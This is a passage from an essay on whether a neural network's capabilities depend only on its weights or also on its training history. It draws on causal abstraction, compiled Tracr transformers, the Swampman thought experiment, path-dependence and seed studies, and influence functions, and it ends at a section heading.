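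One way to resist is to identify the capability with having *any one* of the weight settings that produce it. Once we fix the architecture and the background conditions, there is a definite set of such settings, and by supervenience a model has the capability exactly when its weights are in the set. I see no error in this, but it explains little. A, B and all their reorderings and rescalings belong to the set only because they compute exclusive-or, so to tell whether a new network belongs to it, we would have to work out what that network can do.

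A more interesting reply is that we get many realisers only by describing capabilities loosely. Suppose the bits are noisy, so a 1 may arrive as 0.7 and a 0 as 0.3, and we count an output of 0.5 or more as 1. For the input (0.7, 0.7), the right answer is 0. B outputs 0, but A outputs 0.6, which counts as 1. For (0.7, 0.3), the right answer is 1. A outputs 1, but B outputs 0.4, which counts as 0. So neither network can compute exclusive-or on bits this noisy, and they fail on different inputs. Their capabilities are no longer the same when we describe them in this much detail. Likewise, clock and pizza networks both add perfectly, but their answers have different margins.

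This reply is right that the number of realisers depends on the description, but even the finest description of what a network can do leaves more than one. Such a description would list the network's exact output for every input, and reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes none of those outputs. We could count reorderings and rescalings as the same weights, but then "weights" would mean something more abstract than the numbers in the file. Also, if a description is so fine that no two trained models share a capability, it no longer makes sense to ask whether a second model has it, and people usually talk about capabilities in order to ask that.

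The argument leaves open which realiser a given model will have, which depends on its training history.

### A test for implementing an algorithm

So far we have assumed that we can tell which algorithm a network uses. Even for A and B, where this seems easy, "the network adds angles" or "the network first checks whether both bits are on" can be an explanation made up after the fact. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against such explanations and proposes a theory of *causal abstraction* to avoid them. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effect as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm.

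To apply the test, we need a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The condition is then that, for every intervention we consider,

translation of (network after intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

Researchers usually test this with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which it does.

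To test network A, we use a candidate algorithm that computes two intermediate values, "at least one bit is 1" and "both bits are 1", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. We map the first value to whether h₁ is above zero and the second to h₂, and again count an output of 0.5 or more as 1. When we run A on (0, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If we then replace h₂ with 1, its value for (1, 1), the output drops from 1 to −1, which counts as 0. The algorithm's output also changes from 1 to 0 when we set "both bits are 1" to true. The two outputs match for every other swap of h₁ or h₂ between the four inputs, so A passes with 100% accuracy.

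By this test, B does not implement the same algorithm. Its two neurons are both zero for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so we can't tell from them whether at least one bit is 1. B instead implements "only the first bit is 1, or only the second is". A does not implement that algorithm, because its neurons have the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). In this case, the test gives each network its own algorithm, as we want.

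In trained networks, the variables of an algorithm rarely correspond to individual neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that learned to tell whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work by Geiger and colleagues had found no set of neurons that corresponded to these steps. But when the researchers rotated the space of a layer's activations, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of neurons, they found variables that matched the steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation in two stages, in which one first redescribes the network's states in a reversible way and then groups the resulting variables into those of the algorithm.

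### More than one algorithm for one network

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the redescription may be. This matters because several algorithms can pass the test for the same network, as two papers from 2025 show.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network (two hidden layers of three neurons each) on exclusive-or and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when run alone. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 altogether.

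They also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it would pass the interchange test. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed. Together, the two could be mapped onto the network's activations in 159 different ways, all with 100% accuracy. In further experiments, the number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such mapping.

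The larger of these numbers is less worrying because the circuits only had to give the right answers on their own. The criterion doesn't include the interventions that would show whether they also produce those answers in the whole network. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed a causal test. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments. They found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, which suggests that networks with little spare capacity may be less ambiguous. Nobody could run the full search on a language model, so it's uncertain how far the problem extends to large models.

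In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, *any* algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on *any* network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important conditions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps.

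The idea behind the proof is that if a layer keeps all inputs distinct, its state identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table from that state to the values the algorithm would have. After an intervention, the map can return a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The theorem doesn't apply to our networks A and B because their hidden neurons merge some inputs. A merges (0, 1) with (1, 0), and B merges (0, 0) with (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come much closer to satisfying the condition.

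They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, so that if Kristi is giving, the next word should be Juana. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order in which the names occur. They used a separate, reversible neural network as the map, and tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. It reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the map itself must have been performing the task.

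Limiting the map to rotations and other linear functions avoids this extreme result. In the largest of these models, linear maps came close to full accuracy only towards the end of training, and their accuracy followed the model's own progress on the task. This seems to be good evidence for preferring linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have been learning some of the task too. Some networks, including small ones trained to repeat sequences of symbols, store information non-linearly, so a linear map could miss an algorithm that is there.

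### What the replies leave standing

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They think an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network as the algorithm prescribes, and that this is a real, if minimal, sense of implementing the algorithm, though it may lack explanatory value. Their example is a circuit that compares two pairs of bits. It computes the final answer directly from all four bits and separately records whether the first pair matches. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but this can be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when the recorded value and the final answer are equal. However, to change the value for "the first pair matches" without changing the value for the second pair, an experimenter has to replace one of the circuit's rules. On their definition the circuit still implements the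 natural algorithm, though they see why many people would deny it.

They think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and some evidence supports this standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others in which linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Requiring prediction rules out maps that only memorise their training examples, but it doesn't guarantee a unique algorithm, since two algorithms can make the same predictions for every input anyone tries.

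Méloux and colleagues question whether we need uniqueness at all. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same results, and they use whichever is more convenient. Choosing by convenience seems reasonable if the aim is to predict or control a model. It is less satisfactory if the aim is to find out whether two models realise a capability in the same way, because the answer could depend on which of several acceptable algorithms we pick for each. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, partly because the exact version of the test gives only a yes or a no, even for partial explanations.

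This affects claims about mechanisms but not the argument from multiple realisability, which needs only networks with different weights and the same capability. Someone who reports that a network implements an algorithm should say what kinds of map they allowed and whether the map worked on inputs not used to find it. They should also try the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the fit is no evidence that training put the algorithm there.

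## Whether training history still matters once the weights are fixed

Whether training put an algorithm into a network is a question about the network's past. Supervenience leads to a simple argument that the past makes no further difference to what the network can do now:

1. Models with the same architecture and weights, under the same background conditions, give every output with the same probability.
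2. The same weights could come from training, from copying a file, or from someone typing in the numbers.
3. Whether a model has a capability depends on how reliably its outputs succeed under suitable conditions.
4. Therefore, training history affects a model's present capabilities only through the weights.

In the language of probability, the weights *screen off* the history. With the architecture and background conditions held fixed,

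P(output | weights, history) = P(output | weights)

The one-weight network is a small example of this. Two steps of gradient descent took its weight from 0.5 to 1.46. A second network that starts at 1.3 reaches 1.46 in one step, and a third could have its weight set to 1.46 by hand. All three networks turn an input of 2 into 2.92, and their outputs match for every other input too.

The third premise needs a restriction, though. Suppose the task is to say truthfully whether one's training data included a certain poem. A model trained on the poem and a duplicate whose weights someone typed in both answer yes, but only the first is right, because their histories differ. The example is plausible, since *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that language models' activations linearly encode how recently the models encountered something in training. The argument therefore covers only tasks whose success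 conditions don't involve the model's own past. That still includes arithmetic, programming and nearly everything that benchmarks test.

### Weights that nobody trained

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. The result is a better example of a capability without training than a copied file, because the copy comes from an original that somebody trained. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to what a transformer's parts can do. An instruction that treats each token separately becomes an MLP, and an instruction that gathers information from other tokens becomes an attention head.

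One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "x a c x", an MLP first marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then gives equal weight to every token up to and including the current one and averages their marks, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers for each token. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

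Tracr produces the weights by listing the program's operations and the values each can take, choosing a ready-made block of weights for each operation, assigning the blocks to layers and writing out the matrices. It uses no training examples and computes no derivatives. Lindner and colleagues also compiled a program that sorts numbers. For each number, it counts how many in the list are no larger, and a second attention layer then moves the number to that place. For 30, 10, 20 the counts are 3, 1 and 2. The resulting network can sort in the same sense as one that learned to. Lindner and colleagues describe their compiled models as configurations of weights that "could, in principle, be learned".

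These networks are small and unlike trained ones. Tracr wastefully reserves a separate part of the residual stream for every variable, and it omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that language models normally include. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a later collection of 86 programs with more realistic compiled networks. But those networks were made realistic by training them to match the effects of interventions, so they are no longer examples of competence without training. No one knows how to write a RASP program for holding a conversation, either. For a large language model, the second premise rests on the simpler fact that its weights are a finite list of numbers, and any such list could have been written down without training.

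### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it could recognise anyone or mean anything by its words, because it had never met the people or learned the words.

Lightning could likewise strike a blank disk and leave on it exactly the 758 gigabytes of weights that make up the largest K2-Horizon model. (If each bit were a coin toss, the chance would be about 1 in 2 to the power of six trillion.) When the resulting model outputs "Paris", does the word refer to Paris?

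History matters on teleological theories of mental content, which hold that what a mental state is about depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, 2004). On the usual view, a thing's function is whatever natural selection, learning or a similar process selected it for. Swampman, an imagined physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, has parts with no such history. In *On Swampkinds* (2014, first published in 1996), Millikan accepts that he doesn't think at all, and writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking is.

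But Millikan accepts that Swampman can do things. She grants that, by examining him, we could learn that Davidson speaks French with an accent and can be induced to play the piano. In her view, though, his brain has no purpose and he has no thoughts that refer to anything. A thing can also have a function in this sense without the corresponding ability. In the Encyclopedia's example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even though it can't secrete any. Since neither a function nor an ability requires the other, a theory on which history fixes functions doesn't affect the argument about capabilities.

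Most tests of capability require only that the user get the right answer, and a user who reads "Paris" on the lightning model's screen does. If answering a question about France also requires that the model's word "Paris" refer to Paris, then success again depends partly on the past, and the lightning model fails.

Philosophers also disagree about whether content depends on history. The Encyclopedia describes Bence Nanay's proposal that, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, a newly formed duplicate could have functions too. Also, hardly any real model is like Swampman, who resembles Davidson purely by coincidence. A downloaded model is a copy of a trained one, and a compiled network has a designer.

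### What the next training step depends on

So far the weights have stayed fixed. If training resumes, its effect can depend on more than the weights, because many training algorithms carry other numbers from one step to the next. These numbers are the *optimiser state*. With *momentum*, for example, the algorithm keeps a running total of past derivatives:

new total = 0.9 × old total + current derivative

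new *w* = old *w* − 0.1 × new total

If the one-weight network starts at 0.5 with a total of zero, the first derivative is −8, so the total becomes −8 and *w* becomes 1.3, as before. The next derivative is −1.6, so the total becomes 0.9 × (−8) − 1.6 = −8.8 and *w* rises to 2.18. If we instead copy the weight 1.3 into a new run and start the total at zero, the same step takes *w* to only 1.46. The two networks gave the same output for every input before that step, but afterwards an input of 2 produces 4.36 in the original run and 2.92 in the new one.

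This is an exception if "can learn French from a week of training" counts as a capability. But the running total is also a stored number, and someone could type it in along with the weight. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, note that if the weights and optimiser state fully store the effect of the past, predicting what comes next requires no memory beyond them. For future learning, the argument therefore has to include the optimiser state along with the weights, and hold the upcoming data and training settings fixed.

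### Differences that only training reveals

Networks that give the same outputs can also learn differently because their weights differ. A network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* leaves every input unchanged if *a* and *b* are both 1, and also if *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5. One training step on an input of 1 and a target of 2, without momentum and with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the first version's weights to 1.2 and 1.2, so its output for that input becomes 1.44. The same step changes the second version's weights to 2.1 and 0.9, so its output becomes 1.89.

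In this network, a difference of this kind can't preserve a record of earlier training, at least if the steps are extremely small. The quantity *a*² − *b*² then stays constant, because each step changes *a*² and *b*² by the same amount. Together with the product *ab*, it determines both weights, apart from a shared sign. So if training moves the product from 1 to 2 and back to 1, both weights return exactly to their starting values.

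In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) derived a similar rule for simple recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network from one moment to the next. In the linear version, four quantities calculated from the weights determine the outputs. Six others, called "loss-invisible", have no effect on the outputs but influence how the network learns. When Ger and Barak trained a network on one task, then on another, then on the first again, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. When they added random noise to the targets or used Adam, a common optimiser, the rule no longer held and the invisible quantities drifted.

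Networks with a nonlinear function more readily kept a memory of their earlier training. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of initially identical networks. One network in each pair first learned to remember the sign of the last pulse it received, while the other learned to add up its input over time. Then both learned to imitate the same third network. After a little noise was added to all the quantities, a simple classifier could still tell from the invisible ones which task a network had learned first, but its accuracy on the visible ones fell to chance. The simulations used equations for the ten quantities, and these equations rely on an approximation for very large networks.

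Anyone with the weights could calculate the invisible quantities, so this memory is consistent with screening off. It shows that weights can hold information about the past that doesn't affect any present output.

### The order of the tasks

In larger networks, a trace of earlier training may affect the answers too. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks with the same starting weights on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

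Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks had reached 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps of the common training. He scored the internal difference between two networks as 1 minus a standard measure of how similarly their activations arrange the same images, so zero means full agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In a separate run with five pairs, the average difference was 0.153 after 10,000 common steps and 0.190 after 50,000. Mutlu doesn't claim that the difference grows, since five pairs are too few, but it wasn't shrinking towards zero.

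"Matched" here means equal scores, but the matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of the test images. Across all 20 pairs, after 10,000 common steps, the networks got about 1.4% and 1.5% of images wrong and disagreed on 2.7%, so they seem to have rarely failed on the same image.

The internal difference had little effect on how well new classifiers could use the networks. Mutlu froze the networks and trained classifiers on their activations. With 500 examples per digit, results for the two training histories differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 50, they differed by about 0.6 points.

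This is a small study by a single author, on an easy dataset. It has no control pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but with the images shuffled differently, so we can't tell how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the tasks and how much would have followed from any change in early training. Mutlu showed that the effect doesn't require the two tasks to involve different digits. When the tasks were upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, all five pairs matched in accuracy and the score was 0.162.

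None of this refutes the argument, because Mutlu reset the optimiser state before the common training and gave both networks the same data, so the earlier order could still have an effect only through the weights. The result is evidence of path dependence, which counts against a different claim, that the final data and objective determine which network training produces. Networks trained along different paths can realise much the same capability with different weights.

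A further experiment suggests that the trace may survive through neurons that stop learning. A relu neuron passes back a derivative of zero when its input is negative, so it stops learning if early training has made its input negative for every image. Mutlu replaced relu with a variant that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. After 50,000 common steps, the average score was 0.115, against 0.155 with relu at the same learning rate. The variant's score was lower in all five pairs, though the difference wasn't statistically significant by conventional tests.

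### Predicting from the past or from the present

If training history affected a network other than through its current state, a record of that history should improve predictions even after we had measured the state thoroughly. Hofmann and Mäder tested something close to this. They trained small networks on 12 tasks in succession, varying the kind of task sequence, and then on one common task. At several points they copied the network, reset the copy's optimiser state and trained it for 100 steps on a new task to see how quickly it learned. One model predicted this learning speed from 748 measurements of the current network, and another used the same measurements plus a compact summary of the training history.

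Predictions were 21.4% worse with the summary, with a 90% interval from 91.9% worse to 8.1% better. Hofmann and Mäder had required in advance an improvement of at least 10%. The result is weak evidence that history adds nothing, because they tested on only six training histories and estimated that reliably detecting a 10% gain would take about 200 or more. Overfitting probably caused some of the failure, but a simpler summary they tried later didn't help either.

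Training history did help in predicting something further away, the error at the end of the run, in 1,560 training runs of up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, forecasts from a compact model of the run so far were 30.3% more accurate than using the current error on validation data as the forecast. This advantage fell to 20.9% after 24 passes and to 0.8%, indistinguishable from zero, after 48.

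The early advantage is compatible with screening off, because the current validation error is a single number that leaves out nearly everything about the weights. Two runs may have the same error after 12 passes while one is improving quickly and the other has stalled, and they can be distinguished by their histories. In principle, they could also be distinguished by a complete description of their current states, together with the training settings. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history is informative only while the measured state isn't yet informative about the target, but they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results and make no claim about large models.

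### History as evidence of a mechanism

Training history is also useful because we usually can't work out a large network's mechanism from its weights. For example, the evidence that the modular-addition network didn't use a lookup table depended on knowing which pairs it had trained on. If someone had set the weights by hand, a perfect score would be much weaker evidence, because they could have written in the whole table.

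Millikan's account of Swampman explains why such inferences have limits. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of copies and this explains their likeness. No such copying connects Swampman to humans. Likewise, knowing how trained language models usually work gives us reason to expect a similarly trained model to work the same way, but much less reason to expect this of a file of unknown origin.

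For compiled networks, the history is a program that we can read. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly so that researchers could compare their interpretability tools' output with a known answer. The program can sometimes be recovered from the weights as well. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model on pairs of compiled weights and source programs, then gave it new weights alone. It reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of cases, and over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this result to the simple form of compiled weights, so one shouldn't expect the method to work on a trained language model.

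Some facts about a program's history may not be in the weights. Tracr merges consecutive operations on the same token into one, so a program that doubles a number and then adds 1 in two instructions should compile to the same weights as a program that does both in one. If so, no experiment on the network could show which version the programmer wrote.

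## Which capabilities need which training

A model's training history affects its present capabilities only by determining its weights. Different data, a different data order or a different random initialisation might have produced a model without one of those capabilities. A capability *counterfactually depends* on a feature of training if the model would have lacked that capability had the feature been different and the rest of training the same.

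To test this, an experimenter has to make some choices. If we take the poetry out of a dataset, we can train on less text or put other text in its place. We also have to decide how long to train. And since training is partly random, the answer may vary with the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the data. It is therefore better to compare many runs:

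effect of the data = share of runs that acquire the capability with it − share that acquire it without it

A positive effect is compatible with several claims, which people often run together:

- The data was *needed*: without it, no run acquires the capability.
- The data was *sufficient*: given the rest of the training, every run with it acquires the capability.
- The data only made learning *faster*: runs acquire the capability either way, but sooner with it.

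Every experiment stops at some point, so it's hard to tell whether a model needs a certain kind of training to learn a task or just learns it faster that way. A model that hasn't learned the task after a month without that training might have learned it in the second month. In practice, "needed" has to mean needed within a stated amount of training.

### What checkpoints can show

Going through saved checkpoints to see what came first takes less compute than any other way of studying how a capability develops. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) did this for BERT, a *masked* language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on a word's grammatical relations, for example linking "nests" to "ugly" in a sentence about ugly nests. In all three training runs, this *syntactic attention* appeared abruptly. Soon afterwards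 the model began to do much better on BLiMP, a test in which it has to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair.

Researchers can also follow smaller units, called features, through training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes the activations of two or three checkpoints with one shared list of features to see which ones persist. The checkpoints came from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, detectors for whole grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs, replaced detectors for particular tokens. This continued after accuracy had levelled off.

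Such studies show the order in which things develop. If syntactic attention comes before good grammar, it may have made good grammar possible, but it may also just be easier to learn from the same data, or be a by-product that contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues had reason to take the last two possibilities seriously, because the runs with more syntactic attention did not have better grammar.

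Ablating the heads in the finished model wouldn't show whether the network needed them to learn grammar. Removing them might hurt performance even if the network had stopped relying on them. Even if it does rely on them now, it might have learned grammar another way had they never formed. To find out, someone has to change the training and compare the results.

### A task that needs simpler tasks

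Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran such a comparison on an artificial task. The *parity* of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In their task, each input starts with control bits, and these select which of the remaining task bits count. In a small version with two control bits and four task bits, the first control bit selects the first two task bits and the second selects the last two. If the task bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, the answers are:

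| Control bits | Task bits that count | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The network has a simple subtask when only one control bit is on and the composite task when both are on. The composite task's answer is also the parity of the two simple answers, 0 and 1.

The experiment used 4 control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit selected four task bits, so the composite task was to find the parity of 16. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, either on the composite task alone or on an equal mixture of the composite task and the four simple ones. Of the 40 networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them in less than 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite task alone learned it. Only a fifth of the mixed data was composite,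 so the networks trained on the composite task alone saw five times as many composite examples over the same number of samples, and lack of practice can't explain their failure.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still can't do better than guessing, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the four simple parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second, so they never have to learn the parity of 16 bits directly.

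If this is right, a second hidden layer should help, and it did. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and they took much longer than networks with two. A wider single layer, with about as many weights as the two-layer networks, did no better (16 of 40). But the simple subtasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, which have no later layer to combine the answers in, so some of the subtasks' benefit must come from something else, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

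The result is good evidence that these networks needed the simple subtasks to learn the composite one within 2 billion samples, although zero successes in 40 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The subtasks were not sufficient, since 13 networks failed even with them. A network could also have the capability without training on the subtasks if its weights were copied from a network that had learned it.

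Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. In many domains, developers can train a good specialist model on data from that domain alone. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a large body of text.

### Blocking a structure during training

In the parity experiment, the intervention was on the data. Chen and colleagues instead intervened on a structure inside the network, by adding a term to BERT's training objective:

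new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

With a positive λ, training penalises syntactic attention, and with a negative λ it rewards it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Loss in predicting hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
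| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical capabilities, but add that the suppressed model eventually found other ways to represent some of them. I think the results support only the conclusion with that qualification. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, and the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's margin over chance. Some of its loss may also be general damage, because the penalty discourages attention between related words whatever its purpose, and the model also got worse at tasks other than grammar. Rewarding syntactic attention didn't change the BLiMP score, so more of it wasn't sufficient for better grammar.

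The effect of the suppression also depended on when it ended. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a slightly better model than ordinary training, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty on much longer, syntactic attention never rose suddenly, even after they removed the penalty. The worst time to remove it was around step 6,000, when the suppressed network was partway through learning an alternative strategy. So the same two objectives can produce different models depending on when training switches between them.

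This early experiment used a type of model that few developers now build. A later one tested a better-known claim about *induction heads*. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. After "A B … A", it promotes B. Induction heads form suddenly, at about the time when models get much better at using earlier text. *In-context learning* is learning a task from examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in this kind of learning generally, not only in literal copying.

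Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion weights while greatly reducing the training signal for copying. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model was 13.3% accurate at repeating random sequences, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random reached 93.5%, so the drop was due to the kind of token excluded rather than the number.

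Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for example, the model should continue with "Cairo". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may already be in the prompt. When they excluded such prompts, the altered model was ahead, by 22.1% to 15.1%.

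In-context learning of this kind therefore doesn't seem to need strong copying or the sudden formation of induction heads. It might still need a little of either, because the altered model kept a weak tendency to match repeated tokens. A stricter version, which ignored any token that nearly repeated an earlier pair, did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 tasks where the two differed significantly. But that version ignored more than half of all tokens, so it probably lost useful training along with the copying.

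### The same data with another seed

The main comparison by Şahin and colleagues used one seed per condition, but they report similar trends in two further runs with other seeds on different hardware. Several studies give some idea of how misleading a single run can be.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, so that ten runs of each size are now available. Overall accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both of them at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in the loss during training.

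Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, this means they agree on 62.5%. The seed may thus affect which questions a model gets right without affecting its general level of performance. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, so these runs can't show which matters more.

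For some capabilities, the seed determines whether a model acquires them at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten Pythia runs at each of the same five sizes. One test was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed.

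The success came suddenly, together with new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues took these patterns from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the one before it, in up to 16 heads. This closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints, so the rest of the earlier network must already have been able to use the patterns. Because this experiment intervened on a finished checkpoint, they tested learning separately by training a small transformer on an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern. When they biased its attention towards that pattern, it learned the task almost at once, without the long plateaus of ordinary training.

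How much data a capability needs can also depend on the random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, gave new random values to the last attention layer and output weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They then trained it on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models ended near 0% accuracy, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. With over 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing rate or better.

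A mixture with 10% exam questions was enough to teach the format for some seeds but not others, so an experimenter with a single run could have reported either result. A model three times the size learned the format reliably from the same mixture. The 80 runs started with most of their weights in common, so runs from scratch might vary even more.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Retraining shows what a piece of data contributed, but nobody can retrain a language model once for every document. *Training-data attribution* tries to estimate the result of retraining from a model that already exists. Its classic tool is the *influence function*, which, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, comes from statistics and estimates the effect of giving one training example very slightly more weight. For a training example *z* and a test question *q*,

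influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) lists the derivatives of the error on *z*, one per weight, and determines how training on *z* changes the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the total training error, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the change in directions where it would sharply raise the error on the rest of the data. ∇L(q) then converts the change in the weights into a change in the error on *q*. A positive influence means that *z* lowers that error.

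The one-weight network makes it possible to check the estimate by hand. Suppose there are 100 training examples, all with an input of 1. Half have a target of 1 and half a target of 3, so the total squared error is lowest at *w* = 2. Each example adds 2 to the second derivative, so H = 200. For an example with target 3, the derivative is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. If the test question also has input 1 and target 3, its derivative is −2 too, and

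influence = (−2) × (1/200) × (−2) = 0.02

The formula therefore predicts that removing this example will raise the error on the question by 0.02. Retraining on the other 99 gives *w* ≈ 1.990, and the error rises from 1 to about 1.0203, very close to the prediction.

Now suppose we remove all 50 examples with target 3. Adding up their influences predicts a rise of 50 × 0.02 = 1. But retraining gives *w* = 1 and an error of 4, a rise of 3. The formula describes the effect of very small changes, and removing half the data is a large one. This is a problem for research on capabilities, since a capability probably depends on many documents together.

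For a language model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations, often treating each layer separately. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but developers usually stop training language models well before that.

### How far retraining confirms the estimates

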